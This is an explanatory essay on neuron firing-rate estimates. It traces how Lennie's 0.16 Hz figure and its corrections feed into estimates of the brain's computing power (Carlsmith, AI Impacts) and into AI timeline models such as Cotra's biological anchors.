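Most cortical neurons fire slowly and a few fire much faster, whereas Lennie's 1% figure is based on dividing neurons into strongly active and silent ones. Real firing rates roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The average rate can be several times that of a typical neuron, because the fastest cells contribute so many of the spikes.

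If firing rates followed a lognormal distribution with Lennie's average of 0.16 Hz and an illustrative standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the rate, the median neuron would fire at 0.05 Hz, or once every 19 seconds. The busiest 1% of neurons would produce about a fifth of all spikes, and the busiest 10% nearly three-fifths. If "active" means firing faster than the average, 23% of neurons would be active. With a threshold of 1 Hz, the share would be 2.4%, and with a threshold of 5 Hz, about 0.1%. The energy supply is the same in all three cases, so it cannot determine the percentage of active neurons without a chosen threshold.

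The share of neurons that count as active also depends on the length of time considered. A neuron that averages 0.16 Hz can fire a strong burst of 10 spikes about once every 62 seconds. If all cortical neurons took turns, only 1 in 312 would be strongly active at any instant, but all of them would be at some point in each 62-second period. Lennie's result therefore does not imply that 99% of neurons are permanently idle, though it is equally compatible with a cortex in which a small group of neurons does most of the firing and the rest almost never fire.

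Lennie's percentage is also less certain than his broader claim that activity is sparse. At an average of 1.2 Hz, a neuron could fire a strong burst about every eight seconds, and 2.4% of cortical neurons (1 in 42) could be strongly active at any instant. This is still a small minority, but it is more than twice Lennie's 1%.

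## How the firing rate entered estimates of brain compute and AI timelines

Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz applies only to the cortex, which holds about 19 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Forecasters comparing a whole brain with a computer also needed a rate for the other neurons.

### From the cortex to the whole brain

AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extended the cortical estimate of 0.16 Hz to the whole brain by assuming that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume multiplied by its firing rate. It took the cortex to account for 80% of the brain's volume and, following Lennie, 44% of its energy use. On those figures, the rest of the brain uses more energy per unit of volume and so must fire faster, which raises the whole-brain average to 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 Hz.

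The two percentages describe different pieces of tissue. The 80% comes from anatomical measurements that put the neocortex, including the white matter beneath it, at 1,006 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres. Lennie's 44% is the share of energy used by 475 grams of grey matter, which would fill about 38% of the same brain. Replacing 80% with 38% in the formula gives 0.14 Hz, which is slightly below the cortical rate instead of nearly twice as high. The same correction lowers the group's high estimate from 1.82 to 0.86 Hz.

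The formula is crude even with consistent inputs. It assumes that all energy use scales with spiking, whereas Lennie assigned only about 14% to spikes. It also averages by volume, although a count of signals between neurons should give most weight to the neurons that make the most synapses. AI Impacts estimated that the cortex holds between a third and most of the brain's synapses, so the cortical rate may be as good a guess for the whole brain as either extrapolation.

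The group also looked at recordings from the visual cortex of cats and macaques, where firing rates averaged roughly 3 to 18 Hz. Other studies suggested that at least 90% of neurons are too quiet for electrodes to detect, so the group divided the recorded rates by ten and got 0.3 to 1.8 Hz. It settled on 0.1 to 2 Hz based on both lines of reasoning, though it considered each weak. After the volume correction, only the recordings support the upper half of that range.

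The range also went into an estimate of how much the brain communicates. It treats neurons as points in a network and synapses as links, and counts how many times signals cross a link each second. Supercomputers are measured the same way, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed some 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who had not checked the estimate closely, put little weight on it.

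### Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses

Among Carlsmith's sources, recordings in living animals mostly gave firing rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and the neuroscientists he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. He found the AI Impacts range reasonable, gave most weight to the energy-based estimates and chose 0.1 to 1 Hz. He set the upper limit at 1 Hz partly because Lennie had reached 0.94 Hz only with assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses.

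He used Lennie's average rate and did not need the 1% figure. If neurons make similar numbers of synapses, a given average rate produces the same number of signals whether a few neurons fire quickly or many fire slowly.

With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each arrival. One operation is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. One hundred covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 operations for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for other complications. Multiplying the arrivals per second by the operations per arrival gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

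Many earlier estimates assumed rates much higher than 0.16 Hz. Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 Hz in 1989, Nick Bostrom used 100 Hz in 1998, and Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each of 10¹⁴ connections in 1999. Substituting 0.16 Hz would reduce their results by factors of about 60, 600 and 1,250 respectively. Max Tegmark's 2017 estimate used about 1 Hz, so it would change much less. According to Carlsmith, such estimates range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates.

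### How many arrivals the energy supply allows

Lennie's figures imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex (19 billion neurons with 17,500 each). At a firing rate of 0.16 Hz, these synapses receive about 5 × 10¹³ spikes per second. Half of those spikes release no transmitter, so fewer than 3 × 10¹³ per second affect the receiving neuron. If the rest of the brain uses energy the same way, synapses across the whole brain receive about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ spikes per second, close to the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale.

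The top of that range combines the highest synapse count with the highest rate, and Carlsmith says in an endnote that the energy budget may rule out the combination. A neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike. Lennie's 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, spread over 17,500 synapses, come to about 137,000 per arrival. Sustaining 10¹⁵ arrivals per second would therefore take 1.4 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, slightly more than the 1.3 × 10²⁰ that Lennie's figures imply for the entire brain. The later correction for efficient sodium entry reduces this demand to about 80% of the supply. If 70% of the supply is available for signalling, as Yu and colleagues estimated for resting cortex, the brain could sustain about 9 × 10¹⁴ arrivals per second. Carlsmith's upper figure is therefore about the most that the energy supply could support, even on generous assumptions.

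Energy use is better evidence of how many spikes arrive at synapses than of the firing rate. If neurons make more synapses than Lennie assumed, each spike uses more energy and the supply supports fewer spikes, so the two errors partly cancel when we multiply synapses by rate. In 1989 Merkle made a similar energy-based estimate from the energy needed to carry a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along the way, and got about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. That is about 17 times the figure based on Lennie's energy budget, which also includes the currents in the receiving neurons, its largest single item.

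### How much of the estimate depends on the rate

A model of the brain must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith assumed it would do this at regular time-steps, whether or not any spikes arrive, so the number of operations doesn't depend on the firing rate. A simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the ion currents in the membrane, take about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as for synapses. Carlsmith's default was a simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich that needs 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

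The following table adds that default to the operations at synapses, using the synapse count from Lennie's figures:

| Average firing rate | Arrivals per second | Total FLOP/s at 1 operation per arrival | Total FLOP/s at 100 operations per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 Hz (Lennie) | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1.2 Hz (Yu and colleagues) | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 Hz | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |

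If each spike arriving at a synapse requires only one operation, raising the firing rate from 0.16 to 10 Hz slightly more than triples the total, because firing decisions account for most of the total at the lower rate. If each arriving spike requires 100 operations, the same change multiplies the total by 50. The firing rate therefore matters most in estimates that assume synapses do a lot of computing. Carlsmith thought 10 Hz was possible but unlikely, and noted that it would add one order of magnitude to the high end of his range.

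Programmers could also reduce the compute needed for firing decisions. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over many time steps and work out the whole pattern of output spikes at once. Sarpeshkar appears to count 1,200 operations only when a neuron fires. At 0.16 Hz, this gives about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, and the estimate would again depend on the firing rate.

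The opposite risk for synapses is that a model has to update every one at every time-step. With steps of one millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, about 6,000 times the number of spikes arriving at 0.16 Hz. Some brain simulations do this. Carlsmith assumed that an efficient model could skip idle synapses, and regarded the waste in current artificial networks, which often multiply by zero, as an engineering problem.

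Carlsmith also used Lennie's energy figures to argue that learning adds little to the brain's compute. He counted 28% of cortical energy for maintaining neurons' resting potentials, 13% for restoring ions after spikes and another 13% for spiking itself, so ordinary signalling took over half the total. He reasoned that if operations roughly track energy, including learning would less than double the compute. But Lennie's calculation seems to contain only one 13% share for spikes, plus about 1% for transmitter. Ordinary signalling would then take about 42% of the energy, and learning could raise the compute by a factor of up to 2.4. This hardly affects Carlsmith's conclusion, because he treated the comparison as only suggestive and allowed 1 to 100 operations for learning each time a spike arrives at a synapse.

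Carlsmith derived his upper bound on the brain's computing power from Landauer's principle, not from Lennie's work. The principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If one operation can reproduce whatever the brain does with each erasure, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith considered the argument plausible but not conclusive, and gave a probability below 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

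### Objections to counting by spikes

Counting operations by spikes could miss computation inside the neuron. Dendrites can combine their inputs in complicated ways and produce their own spikes. In 2017 Jason Moore and colleagues recorded dendrites in rats and found that they spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might dominate the brain's energy use. Lennie's budget has no separate item for such spikes, so if Moore and colleagues are right, less energy remains for spikes along axons.

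In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Running such a network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. When they removed the currents through one type of glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

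Carlsmith called this interesting evidence for very high estimates but gave it limited weight, because a smaller network might do the same job and the team was predicting voltages and individual spikes more precisely than the brain's tasks may require. He also pointed out that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do equally hard computations. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't be used to run a supercomputer's calculations.

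Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a more general reply. Dendrites form a tree, so a neuron can't have more branching points than inputs, and this limits how many extra operations the dendrites can require. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. Dividing the inputs among 10 dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises the total only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would grow only about elevenfold.

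This reply is weaker when neurons fire slowly, because it assumes that the model processes every input at every time-step. At 1 Hz, 1,000 synapses together receive only one spike per millisecond, which takes one operation to process, while updating 100 dendritic branches in that millisecond would take another 1,000. At 0.16 Hz, the branches would need about 6,000 times as many operations as the spikes. A lower firing rate reduces the computation needed for synapses but not for dendrites, so dendrites make up a larger share of the total. Carlsmith acknowledged the problem, and answered that many models of dendrites use fewer branches and that a program may not need to update them every millisecond.

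Neurons also exchange signals without spikes. At electrical synapses, ions flow directly from one cell to another, and a model might have to update them every millisecond. Even if electrical synapses were a thousand times rarer than chemical ones, they would then need as many updates in total as chemical synapses receiving one spike per second. Carlsmith added no compute for them, mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor.

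Counting every spike may overestimate the computation needed to match the brain, just as counting the operations needed to simulate every transistor in a computer chip would greatly overestimate the chip's useful arithmetic. Weighing this and other considerations, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. He had also made an estimate that needs no firing rate, by scaling up artificial systems that imitate parts of vision, and much of the resulting range overlapped with the range based on spikes.

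### From computing power to dates

Computers could already perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when Carlsmith published his report. A V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, could perform about 10¹⁴, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. He stressed that this was weak evidence of when AI would match people, because someone would still have to create the software, and training a system takes far more computation than running it.

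His colleague Ajeya Cotra addressed training in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a model of when companies could afford to train AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the median for the brain but raised it to 10¹⁶ for an AI system, judging that early systems would be less efficient. This tenfold increase is larger than the 7.5-fold difference between Lennie's 0.16 Hz and the later estimate of 1.2 Hz.

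Cotra then estimated how many operations training would require. The simplest approach multiplies the brain's computing power by the time a person takes to grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ operations. Other approaches start from the amount of data a neural network of the brain's size would need, or from the amount of computation evolution performed, and give far larger totals. Cotra combined the approaches and put the median date at around 2050.

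A tenfold error in the brain figure would move such a date by a few years. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches a ceiling. At those rates, a training run ten times as demanding becomes affordable in about two and a half years, or about four once spending levels off. The effect is larger for the approaches based on neural networks, because a bigger network also needs more data. Cotra assumed that data grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a tenfold larger network takes about 63 times as much training. That would delay the date by roughly four and a half to seven and a half years.

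Later revisions had little to do with neuroscience. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI might advance built on Cotra's anchors. His best guess was that training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs.

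By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from the measured performance of AI systems. In August, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. Greenblatt noted that this length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also extrapolated METR's trend. Neither method requires an estimate of the brain's computing power.

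The anchors can now be compared with actual training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that this figure includes the later stages of training, and another user replied that the largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. A run of 10²⁶ operations is 100 times the total for a human upbringing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only a ten-billionth of Davidson's 10³⁶, which assumed older, less efficient algorithms. Those two benchmarks differ by a factor of a trillion, whereas a tenfold error in the brain's computing power would change either one by a factor of 10 to about 60.
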